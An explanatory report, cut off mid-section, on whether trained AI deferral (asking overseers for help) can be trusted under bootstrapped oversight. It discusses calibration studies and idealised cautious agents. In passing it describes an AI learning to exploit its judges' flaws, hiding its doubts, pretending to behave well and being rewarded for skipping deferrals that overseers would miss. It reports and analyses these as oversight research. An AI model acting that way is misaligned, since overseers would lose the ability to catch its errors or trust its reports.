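# Can Bootstrapped Oversight Make an AI's Trained Deference Trustworthy?

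## How an AI decides to ask for help, and where training comes in

In artificial intelligence, deferral means a system hands a decision to a human or another overseer, or asks for help, instead of acting on its own judgment. A program that screens loan applications may pass a doubtful one to a loan officer, and a coding assistant may ask the user to confirm before it deletes a database. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from a 1970 rule, under which a classifier may decline to classify, to "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning that also takes into account how often the human expert is wrong.

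Deferral matters for AI safety because nobody can check every action of a system that takes thousands a day, but a person could answer the few questions it raises, if it raises the right ones. But present systems learn to ask for help through training, which somebody has to supervise. People disagree about whether a safeguard produced this way can take over part of the supervisors' work. One proposal for making this possible is bootstrapping, in which developers use each AI they have overseen and corrected to help oversee the next, more capable one.

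Writers on the subject use "deference" to mean either an AI yielding to people or people relying on an AI's judgment because they think it better than their own. Bootstrapping involves both, so this report calls the first "deferral" and the second "handing over to AI". In bootstrapping, an AI asks its overseers for help, and the overseers rely on an earlier AI to tell them whether the newer one asked often enough.

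The mentor is whoever receives the question and decides in the AI's place. This is often a human, but it can be a stronger AI. The overseer judges the AI's behaviour, in training or in a later audit. One person may do both jobs, but a mentor has to know what to do, while an overseer has to be able to tell whether the AI should have asked.

### When asking is worth its cost

Whether an AI should ask and whether it does ask are separate matters, so there are four possible outcomes.

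| | The AI asks | The AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| It should ask | Justified question | Missed deferral |
| It should not ask | Needless question | Justified action |

A mentor can easily see when an AI wastes their time with a needless question. But when the AI should have deferred and didn't, people find out only if something goes visibly wrong or someone checks.

An AI can also miss a deferral without making a mistake, as when it guesses on a doubtful case and happens to be right. If it acts on excellent grounds and fails, it has made a mistake but has not missed a deferral. A single outcome therefore rarely shows whether the AI should have asked. To judge that, the overseer needs some idea of how often the AI is right on cases of that kind.

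DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the simplest rule for when an AI should ask. Let a question cost c_l, the mentor's time and effort, and let a wrong action cost a larger amount, c_w. A correct action costs nothing. If p is the AI's chance of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking always costs c_l. Asking is the cheaper course when c_l is smaller than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

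p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose asking a question counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 4. The threshold for acting is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An AI that is right 65% of the time on some kind of case, but estimates its chances at 80%, will act because its estimate is above the threshold. Each such action is a missed deferral, since acting has an average loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, compared with 1 for asking.

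DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold. Overconfidence of fifteen percentage points lowers the 75% threshold to an effective 60%, so the AI fails to ask for help whenever its true chance of being right is between those two figures. The harm depends on the stakes. If an error is fifty times as bad as a question, the threshold rises to 98%, and the same bias lowers it to 83%. An AI that then acts with an 85% chance of being right causes an expected harm 7.5 times that of asking.

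The rule assumes that the mentor is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption in a model of one AI that hands work to a stronger one. If the mentor is right with probability q, the expected loss from asking is the penalty for asking plus the expected loss from the mentor's errors, and the threshold falls to q − c_l/c_w. In the example above, a q of 90% lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%. The AI in the example is also at 65%, so asking and acting now have the same expected loss. What counts as a missed deferral therefore depends on how good the mentor is. Asking is never worthwhile on problems where the mentor does no better than the AI. Shaikh holds q constant for simplicity and acknowledges that a real helper would do worse on harder queries.

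### Calibration

All of this depends on p, which the AI can only estimate. The AI's estimates are calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

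To ask for help at the right times, an AI needs confidence estimates that are calibrated and that separate hard cases from easy ones. Lin and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which answers to doubt. For example, an AI that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every answer would never ask for help if it asked only when its confidence fell below 75%. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate hard cases from easy ones.

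Averages can also hide a model's errors in judging its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But on particular kinds of case, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, and these errors happened to cancel out in the average.

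An AI can also be well calibrated about each step of a task and badly wrong about whether the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. An agent has to complete two steps, each succeeds half the time, and it reports 50% for each, so both reports are calibrated. If both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails on that toss, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two reports gives 25% in either case.

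Shaikh proves that at the right threshold, the excess loss from bad decisions is at most the loss from an error times the average gap between the AI's estimate and the best estimate the evidence allows. His simulation shows that such gaps do most harm when queries the weaker AI would fail have the same warning signals as queries it would get right. As the share of failures with these misleading signals rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The weaker AI also asked for help less often, on 37% of queries instead of 47%, so someone tracking only its requests would have thought it needed less help.

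### An agent that asks by calculation

In one line of theory, the agent decides to ask for help by reasoning about what it does not know. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and can let a mentor choose its next action at any time.

The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what it will observe and what reward it will receive after any sequence of actions. It gives every model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule as it observes more. To choose an action, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then calculates the reward each plan would bring under the least favourable of the selected models. It prefers the plan with the highest worst-case reward, and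 that reward is the pessimistic value.

For example, an agent with β set to 0.95 might assign four models probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. The top three total 98%, so the agent considers only those. A novel plan is worth 0.9 under the first model, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. A familiar plan is worth 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The novel plan is clearly better on average, but the agent compares the plans by their worst cases, or pessimistic values. These are 0 for the novel plan and 0.5 for the familiar one, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. Raising β to 0.99 would bring in the fourth model and make the agent more cautious.

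An agent like this would hardly ever try anything new, so it needs the mentor. It keeps a set of models of how the mentor behaves, separate from its world-models, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help if this reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. For example, suppose the mentor's reward is 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent asks if the margin is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. It also always asks when the pessimistic value is zero, meaning that every plan available to it would earn no reward under at least one world-model it considers plausible.

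Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent's own policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never itself cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it which events to avoid.

The proof of the last result uses a world-model that matches the real world exactly until some event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. The event could be a catastrophe that nobody has thought to describe. Until it occurs, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so the model never becomes less probable relative to the true one. A pessimistic enough agent therefore keeps it among the models it considers. Under that model, any plan that causes the event is worth nothing, so the agent either picks another plan or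 asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent never breaks precedent in this way is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave the model that predicts disaster. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 makes this probability at least 99%, while a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would concentrate the agent's probabilities on the truth, so β would not need to be so close to 1.

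The guarantees rest on assumptions that no real system meets in full. The agent's world-models must include the true environment, and its mentor-models must include the mentor's actual policy. The rewards the agent receives must stay above some positive minimum, so that it can imagine a reward of zero but never receives one. A set of world-models broad enough to make the first assumption safe would include practically every computable world, which would make the calculation intractable. The performance results also hold only in the limit of infinite time and do not specify how long the agent takes to get close to that limit. Finally, the mentor must be trustworthy, because the theorem does not rule out the agent handing control to a mentor who causes the catastrophe.

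Later work has removed some of these limits. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get the same caution more simply. Their agent's world-models allow for a huge negative reward, although the real rewards never fall below zero. An agent used to good rewards therefore risks losing a lot for little gain if it tries something new. It defers to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to a fixed level, and also at random moments that become rarer with time. They also give a rate, with the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor growing roughly as the two-thirds power of the total number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps. The agent is still not computable, and its world-models must still include the true one.

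Other work does not rely on Bayesian inference. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) guarantees, with high probability, that an agent avoids catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study worlds in which some errors are permanent. Their agent applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Both the number of questions it asks and its losses relative to a good policy grow more slowly than the time it spends working, so it needs the mentor less and less. These results make it hard to argue that an agent cannot, in principle, safely become self-sufficient by asking for help.

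### What a language model learns instead

The AI systems now in use are mostly large language models, networks trained first to continue text and then to behave as assistants. Such a model produces a request for help as it does any other output, because training has made that output likely in the situation. It does not keep an explicit list of hypotheses about the world or calculate a worst case to compare with a mentor's prospects, and none of the theorems above covers it. Whether designers could build deferral into such a system without training is a separate dispute.

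To ask for help well, a model must detect its own uncertainty, report it, and act on that report. Training shapes all three abilities, and a model can be good at one but bad at another.

To notice that it may be wrong, a model needs an internal signal that varies with its chance of being wrong, and there is good evidence that such signals exist. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers used a model's internal activity to distinguish questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model could answer. They also cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that found large models roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted. In Shaikh's scheme, by contrast, developers fit the estimate of competence directly to past runs they have already marked as right or wrong.

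The study by Kadavath and colleagues found that tuning on human feedback, the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant, can make the model's reports of its confidence less reliable and more overconfident. A single number also doesn't show why the model is unsure. A model might be "70% sure" because the request is ambiguous, in which case it should ask a clarifying question, or because it lacks a fact, in which case it should search or defer.

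Models seem to do worst at acting on the confidence they report. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows that in Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models, confidence predicts when the model declines to answer. But the model became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. When told what threshold to use, it gave its own confidence too little weight.

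DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured something similar by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and finding the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% to above 100%. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would escalate most decisions even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, and neither did its estimate of its own accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated often, while GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy on most kinds of case but still went ahead without asking.

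*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests the gap between having a signal and using it more strictly. Seven open models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could answer alone or consult an expert for a points deduction. A correct answer earned one point. In the condition with the largest deduction, consulting left the model at minus half a point or worse even when the expert was right, while answering alone never scored below zero. Consulting was therefore the worse choice however unsure the model was, yet the models still did it in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

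All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they largely ignored the other factors that should have affected the decision. When consulting was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, an ideal decision-maker with the same confidence would have asked more often by 42 to 72 percentage points. The models' rates changed by between −4.3 and +5.6 points. Given the accuracies and costs, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Trouble comparing numbers doesn't explain this, because every model could nearly always pick the larger of two.

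Asking for help too often on a quiz is a minor fault, and developers can train much of it away. But training a model in one part of the decision does not teach it the others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught a model to apply the cost rule almost without error when the prompt stated the likely accuracy. When they left that figure out, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%.

Training the estimate of doubt requires someone who knows which answers were right, and training the decision to ask also requires someone who can judge which questions were worth asking. The theoretical agents require less human knowledge. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their mentor has to know a safe action but need not recognise every catastrophic one. An overseer who trains a language model to ask must recognise the cases in which it should have asked but did not.

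## The charge that the safeguard depends on what it was meant to replace

Developers want an AI to ask for help because they cannot check everything it does. To train the habit, though, somebody has to check whether the AI asked when it should have. Critics see a circle here, and their argument has four premises:

1. Deferral protects people only if the AI's uncertainty reports, meaning what it says or signals about its chance of being wrong, are accurate and honest.
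2. In present systems, training shapes those reports.
3. Overseers can reward only what they can judge.
4. Where the AI knows more than its overseer, the overseer cannot tell justified silence from a missed deferral.

If all this is true, deferral has the same limits as the oversight that produced it.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to adjust drug doses and pass doubtful cases to a pharmacist, who also judges its behaviour in training. The AI raises a patient's dose without asking. If the pharmacist knows the drug well, she can judge whether it should have asked. But if the AI acted on an interaction between five drugs that she has never heard of, she can't tell whether it had good grounds or was overconfident. She must either guess how to grade it or leave the case out of training.

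### How well the premises hold

Deferral can do some good even when the AI's reports are poor. The hospital can require approval for every dose above a fixed limit, whatever the AI's confidence. It can also correct for a known bias. If the AI is always fifteen points overconfident, raising the AI's threshold for acting by fifteen points cancels the error. But a fixed limit covers only the dangers somebody foresaw, and a model's bias can change from one kind of case to the next, as GPT-5-mini's did. The hospital does depend on the AI's reports to catch dangers nobody foresaw.

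Training shapes the reports, but overseers do not have to create the underlying signal of doubt. Models seem to acquire much of it while learning to predict text, before anyone has judged their requests for help. Overseers do have to teach models to report doubt and act on it, because a model that has doubts but doesn't report them looks the same from outside as one that has none.

Overseers can also reward some work they could not have judged by looking at it. A computer can run a program's tests, and a blood test a week later may show whether a dose was right. With enough results, the pharmacist learns how often the AI is right on a given type of case, and so whether it should have asked. The third premise therefore causes trouble only where results never come, come too late or are too few to be useful. The premise is also about what overseers reward, which may differ from what the AI learns.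 None of the four premises rules out that a model that learned to ask on ten thousand checkable cases might also ask sensibly on cases that nobody can check.

Even when an AI knows more than its overseers, checking its answer is often easier than finding it. A pharmacist who would never have discovered the five-drug interaction may confirm it in an afternoon once the AI explains it. Or she may notice that the AI never looked at the patient's kidney results, in which case it should have asked, however much it knew about the drugs. The fourth premise holds for the remaining cases, which make up the verification gap between what an AI can do and what its overseers can check.

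In that gap, training can make an AI ask less than it should, because the pharmacist notices every needless question but only some of the wrong actions. With the earlier losses of 1 for a question and 4 for an error, the right threshold for acting is 75%. If she notices half the errors, the average penalty for acting is (1 − p) × 4 × ½, or 2(1 − p), where p is the AI's chance of being right. The penalty for asking is still 1, so an AI that learns to keep its penalties low will act whenever p is above 50%. If she notices only a quarter of the errors, the average penalty for acting never exceeds the penalty for asking, and the AI has no reason to ask.

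She could restore the right threshold by doubling the penalty for each error she notices in the first case, or quadrupling it in the second. But she would have to know what share of the errors she misses, and that share would have to be the same for every kind of case. She probably misses the largest share where the AI's knowledge most exceeds hers.

Even if the critics are right on every point, deferral can save a lot of work. The pharmacist might judge two thousand cases in training, and the AI might then handle a million similar ones and ask her about a few thousand. The critics argue that she gains no dependable protection in cases she could not have judged herself, which are the cases that worry people about more capable systems.

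### Judges who share a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a sharper version of the charge in 2025 to Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who had argued that people could hand safety research over to AIs. Citing the programmer's rule "garbage in, garbage out", Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments they would be right to trust.

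Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Suppose that in 2020 the foundation believes, mostly out of social conformity, that human-level AI will arrive in about 2050. It wants an AI that would honestly tell it that conformity is the main reason for this belief. But it is allowed to train the AI only on its own writings, with nothing from critics such as MIRI. Whenever it runs an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, its judges give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. Yudkowsky asked how approval and disapproval from these judges could produce an AI with better views than theirs.

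He accepted that machine learning can get from "I can verify whether this problem was solved" to a system that solves it. When people can't verify solutions, he expected training to produce a system that finds and exploits its judges' flaws. He said MIRI would face the same difficulty if it used its own verdicts to train an AI.

The example also applies to deferral. Suppose the foundation trains its AI to ask whenever an assumption in its work looks doubtful, and the AI asks whether the staff are sure about 2050. The judges are sure, so they mark the question as unnecessary. After enough of these marks, the AI learns not to ask the question the foundation most needed to hear.

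The charge depends largely on the judges all being wrong in the same way. If 101 judges each had an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time, and an AI trained on their combined verdicts could easily do better than any one of them. But adding judges doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Yudkowsky's ban on outside writings matters less than it might seem. Real developers train a model on text from every side of a dispute, so its training data may well include the better argument, but if the judges reward the worse one, the model still learns to give the worse one.

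Clymer's answer was to build up to the hard cases through a series of AIs, each only slightly more capable than the last. This requires some evidence about each AI that does not come from the AI itself or from the judges' shared beliefs.

### When a circle is vicious

Every skill comes from some kind of training, and that is no reason to distrust it. A junior doctor learns from consultants when to call a consultant. His judgement depends causally on theirs, but the hospital can still check whether he calls at the right times, because his patients get better or worse regardless of what his teachers believed. If the hospital's only evidence for his judgement were his own word, it would have to trust him already to justify trusting him. Similarly, it does little harm that overseers trained an AI's uncertainty reports, as long as they have other evidence that the reports are honest.

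Philosophers have studied this second kind of dependence through an example Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes it. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She then compares that belief with the reading and counts the reading as correct. She repeats this many times without ever checking the tank, and concludes from the perfect record that the gauge is reliable. She would have got the same record from a gauge that always read too high. Vogel called this reasoning bootstrapping, but in AI the word refers to a kind of staged training.

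The hospital would make Roxanne's mistake if it reviewed a year of the AI's logs, assumed that every dose the AI was confident about was correct, and concluded that the AI had never failed to defer when it should have.

It could also ask the AI whether it reports its doubts honestly. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) illustrates this with a visitor to an island of knights, knaves and fools. Knights always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves always answer them incorrectly, and fools answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. If the three types are equally common, this raises the chance that he is a knight only from 33% to 40%, and it raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount, because every knight, every knave and half the fools would say yes.

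Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that the mistake is to trust a source of unknown reliability about anything, and that using the source to judge itself involves no special error. On this view, Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she trusted the gauge's petrol reading. The hospital goes wrong when it first accepts the AI's unchecked report of its confidence about a dose, long before it draws any conclusion about the AI's honesty.

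Other philosophers are more tolerant of this kind of circularity. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers an argument that the senses are reliable because, say, 97% of a sample of perceptual beliefs turned out to be true. We can only find that out by using the senses. The conclusion is not among the premises, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on it in practice. Alston holds that the argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first showing that perception is reliable. The argument cannot persuade anyone who seriously doubts the senses.

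This defence does little to help someone who wants to trust an AI's uncertainty reports. Alston offers it for what he calls basic sources of belief, where any otherwise good argument that the source is reliable has to rely on the source itself. Nobody can check perception without perceiving something, but a pharmacist can check many of an AI's reports against blood tests. She also has a positive reason to doubt the reports, because researchers have found that models are often overconfident. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a circular argument cannot remove such a doubt, since the doubt applies to its premises too.

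Critics ask for too much, however, if they require proof that a source is reliable before it can provide knowledge. In a 2002 paper on "easy knowledge", the philosopher Stewart Cohen argued that without this requirement, it becomes too easy to know that a source is reliable. But the proof must itself come from a source, which then needs its own proof, and eventually the chain returns to a source already used. Neither human overseers nor AIs could meet this standard.

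A procedure passes a more modest test if it could produce a result that counts against the source it examines, and if at least some of its evidence comes from outside that source. An example in Cohen's *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010) shows why the first condition matters. Someone tests his colour vision by looking at a series of cards. The first looks red, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked, and he does the same with the rest. Cohen points out that he knew before he started that every card would count in his favour, so going through them cannot confirm anything.

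Cohen concedes that the man has some evidence that his eyes are working, since the colours could have flickered or changed as he looked but did not. This evidence is weak, because the test would not reveal it if red things always looked green to him. More generally, looking for inconsistencies can expose random errors but misses systematic ones.

Here is how the test applies to some ways in which the hospital might check its AI.

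| Procedure | Could it count against the AI? | Does outside evidence enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the AI whether it reports its doubts honestly | Rarely | No |
| Treat every confident action as correct | No | No |
| Ask the same question in several wordings and compare the answers | Yes, if its errors vary | No |
| Have a pharmacist review only the cases the AI raised | For needless questions, but not for missed deferrals | Yes |
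| Have a second AI, trained by the same judges, review a random sample | Yes, except for errors the two AIs share | In part |
| Compare stated confidence with later blood tests | Yes | Yes |

The pharmacist reviews only the cases the AI raised, so she can't find the ones where it should have deferred but didn't. Her review is easy to mistake for a good check because she is an independent expert and can produce plenty of criticism. To find missed deferrals, she has to look at actions the AI took without asking.

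Comparing many answers may be worth more than the table suggests. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that believing a witness is reliable merely because he says so is dogmatic, but that judging him by critically studying a large body of his testimony can be reasonable. Like a liar with a long story, an AI that hides its doubts has to stay consistent across thousands of related cases. But a capable AI may manage this well, and an honest AI with a mistaken belief need not contradict itself.

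The second AI is independent enough to catch mistakes peculiar to the first, but probably not mistakes they share. In Alston's example, someone reports a goldfinch outside the window. A camera could confirm the report, but somebody would have to look at the photograph, which means relying on the senses again. The camera would still expose a birdwatcher who was lying or had poor eyesight, but not a fault in everyone's vision. Similarly, if both AIs learned from judges who believed that a certain drug was safe, neither is likely to question a dose of it.

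Even a source that has passed a fair test does not become more trustworthy just because people keep using it. In Cohen's example, a reader who knows that a newspaper is reliable believes its first sentence and then becomes slightly more confident about the second. He argues that she is not entitled to the increase, because she never checked the first sentence and so learned nothing new about the newspaper. Similarly, if tests on known cases show that the hospital's AI is right 90% of the time when it acts alone, a year of unchecked decisions gives no reason to raise that figure. The absence of visible accidents during that year is evidence of reliability only to the extent that mistakes would have been visible.

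### Building deferral in

Designers might avoid this circularity by building deferral into an AI, so that nobody has to reward it. Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent, for example, uses a calculation over its own hypotheses to decide when to ask for help, and no overseer ever judges whether it was right not to ask.

Such an agent also needs less from the human, who only has to act safely when asked. In other schemes, a mentor watches an AI and steps in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that this mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have caused it when acting alone.

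The safeguard depends on strong assumptions. Earlier work on cautious agents often assumed that the agent already knows, at least roughly, how likely every action is to lead to every result. Cohen and Hutter object that to learn this, the agent would have to observe every kind of failure it is supposed to avoid. Their own agent doesn't need this knowledge, but its hypotheses must already include the truth about the world and the mentor. They also cite Kosoy's 2019 result that an agent's losses are limited in worlds with permanent mistakes if it has an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one.

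*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, describes an agent that asks for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already seen the mentor handle, so it needs no list of world-models. This works if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn. The paper also proves that, without such regularity, any agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent therefore needs a measure of similarity that matches what is dangerous. Two prescriptions that differ by a single decimal point may look almost identical, though one would kill the patient. In a language model, the measure of similarity would itself come from training.

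In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions of its own. It would generate many competing explanations of the data and answer questions with probabilities averaged over them. Developers could use it as a guard that estimates how likely another AI's plan is to cause harm and blocks the plan if the risk is too high. For this to work, the neural network must come close to the correct averages, and it must not develop goals while being trained only to explain and predict.

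Because the idealised agent's calculations are intractable, Cohen and Hutter can only suggest that workable approximations may preserve their results. In practice, the approximation would probably be a trained network. Training that network would still differ from training deference directly, because designers can score its predictions against data without anyone having to judge whether it should have asked for help.

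But developers cannot use data to test the part of the design that prevents unprecedented disasters, which is the world-model that predicts disaster after an event that has never happened. A network that had lost this model would predict all the past data just as well, so developers could test it against every record they had and not discover that it had stopped being cautious.

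## The case that step-by-step training makes the circle harmless

A defender of trained deferral can accept all four premises of the charge. Overseers can judge only some cases, so they should start with those and then use the trained AI to help them judge harder ones. If the AI's work never gets far ahead of what somebody can check, it matters much less that its overseers trained it to defer.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had worked out much of this reply by 2017. Joshua Clymer defended a version of it against Yudkowsky in 2025, and Ryan Greenblatt put forward another in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). All three were mainly interested in how people could come to rely on AIs more capable than themselves. Applied to asking for help, their ideas suggest this procedure:

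1. Train the AI on tasks where the overseers know the right answer, and reward it for asking when it should and acting when it should.
2. Keep some of these checkable cases out of training and test the AI on them.
3. Audit a sample of the actions the AI took without asking, with help from an AI that has already passed such tests.
4. Retrain the AI on the missed deferrals the audit finds, then test it again.
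5. Use the corrected AI to make harder cases checkable.
6. Start again with those cases and, usually, a slightly more capable AI.

Suppose a software company wants a coding agent that does much of its engineers' work and asks them when it is unsure. The company starts with small database queries, such as how many customers renewed in March. The engineers already have the right figures for 5,000 of these, so they can measure how often the agent gets each kind right. It gets 97% of plain counts right, but only 60% of queries that cross time zones. At the earlier threshold of 75%, the agent should do the plain counts alone and ask about the time zones, and the engineers reward it for doing so. They keep 1,000 queries out of training, including every one about refunds, to test whether the agent also asks when it should on a kind of query it wasn't trained on.

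Next, the agent makes changes that span many files. In one, it alters how the system stores addresses, editing fourteen files, and the change passes every test. But an old billing script, which no test covers, still reads addresses in the old format. An engineer would need a day to work out whether the agent should have asked first. So the company takes a random sample of the changes the agent made without asking and gives them to copies of the earlier version trained on small queries. These copies list every place in the code that reads an address, write a small test for each, and mark the places the newer agent never looked at. The engineer spends an hour reviewing what they marked. Where the agent had no good reason to think its change was safe, she records a missed deferral, and the company trains the agent on it.

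Finally, the agent makes design choices, such as whether to keep all customers in one database or split them by region. Engineers may not notice a bad choice until traffic has grown for six months. But the agent that learned to handle multi-file changes can build both designs in miniature and run a simulated year of traffic through each. It can also turn the company's old projects into test cases, because the engineers know how those turned out. The company has to keep those outcomes out of the training data of the agent being tested.

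Each of these checks could count against the agent, and some of the evidence comes from outside it, so the engineers avoid the mistake Roxanne made with her petrol gauge. But less of the evidence comes from outside as the work gets harder. The engineers have the right figures for database queries, while for design choices they depend largely on simulations that an earlier agent built. There are four arguments that this reliance is reasonable.

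### Checking is often easier than doing

An engineer can often confirm a fault she would have struggled to find, just as the pharmacist could confirm the five-drug interaction once the AI explained it.

Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* extends this advantage by giving the overseer more time than the AI, and the AI's own help. The AI, Arthur, chooses its actions by predicting how the human overseer, Hugh, would rate them. Occasionally Hugh actually rates an action, and Arthur learns from his rating. Before giving it, Hugh can consult another copy of Arthur, which he oversees in the same way. As Arthur learns, its advice helps Hugh give better ratings, so Arthur learns from an increasingly capable overseer.

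Christiano claims that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one if it thinks for long enough. Oversight need not take much time overall if overseers check only a sample of actions. If the coding agent spends a minute on each action, and an engineer with several copies of it spends eight hours checking one action in 500, the checking averages less than a minute per action.

The advantage might even hold against an AI that tries to hide its doubts. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argues that judging whether a proposed plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing a plan that does. If he is right, overseers could recognise a deception they would never have thought of, though they would still need an accurate description of the plan.

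Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is work that is not much easier to check than to do. Redwood Research gives the example of long projects full of messy conceptual reasoning. If such a project would take people years to do, checking it might take them many months or years. AI help could speed up the checking, but Greenblatt is unsure that it would do so by a large factor in every domain that matters. Software design probably falls between work that is easy to check and work that is not. A simulation can show that a database will handle ten times the traffic, but not whether it will suit a product the company hasn't thought of yet.

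### Small steps mean small changes

Clymer answered Yudkowsky by proposing a chain of simulated experts. Developers would first build an AI that faithfully imitates a leading researcher, such as Yudkowsky, doing three months' work. Copies of this AI would then build and check an imitation of the same researcher doing six months' work, which would in turn build a twelve-month version, and so on. Eight doublings would extend three months to 64 years. Clymer was willing to bet that ten copies with three months each could tell whether the six-month version was as competent as the real researcher would be.

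The size of the steps matters because a trained system is most reliable on cases like those it learned from. Clymer argued that if each new task differs only slightly from the last, an AI that has behaved well so far should keep doing so unless it was pretending. Overseers would then mainly need to detect pretence. He did not know how hard that would be, but he thought it more tractable than a single leap from easy work to very hard work.

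The same reasoning applies to uncertainty reports. Suppose the coding agent reports 90% confidence in its one-file changes and is right 90% of the time. On two-file changes it reports 88% and is right 85% of the time. The engineers find the three-point gap by testing on cases they kept out of training, and they correct it before they let the agent change four files at once. If they had gone straight to thirty-two files, the agent might have reported 80% and been right half the time, and the engineers would have had few cases they could check to find the problem.

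The steps must be small in whatever respect affects the agent's accuracy. For design choices, the delay before a fault appears probably matters more than the number of files. The company could start with choices whose faults appear within a day, then double the delay at each stage until it reaches 256 days. But if the engineers wait for the results of each stage before starting the next, the nine stages take 511 days, and by then the company will probably have replaced the agent. The company can avoid most of the wait only if it has enough old projects to learn from.

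Clymer meant the chain as an illustration and does not expect it to be an efficient way to make more capable AIs safe. He expects developers to build AIs somewhat smarter than people by training them mostly on huge numbers of generated tasks with checkable answers. Developers would then tune these AIs on work that is harder to check. The AIs would build their successors in much the same way until they found better methods.

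In the final tuning, he would look closely at how an AI changes its mind. If it responds to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do, and isn't secretly working against its developers, he would expect its conclusions after long thought to be about as good as those people's. The same idea is useful for deferral. Engineers can show the coding agent a failed load test and see whether it becomes less confident that splitting the database is right and whether it now checks with them, even though nobody can say exactly how confident it should be.

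### Needless questions are cheap

Overseers do not need perfect uncertainty reports if they can accept the AI asking too often. Suppose a question takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and a bad change to the database takes 500 minutes to repair. The agent should then act without asking only when it is more than 98% sure the change is safe. If the engineers doubt the agent's calibration on a new kind of work, they can set the threshold higher. Every hundred extra questions take 1,000 minutes, so they are worth asking if they prevent more than two bad changes.

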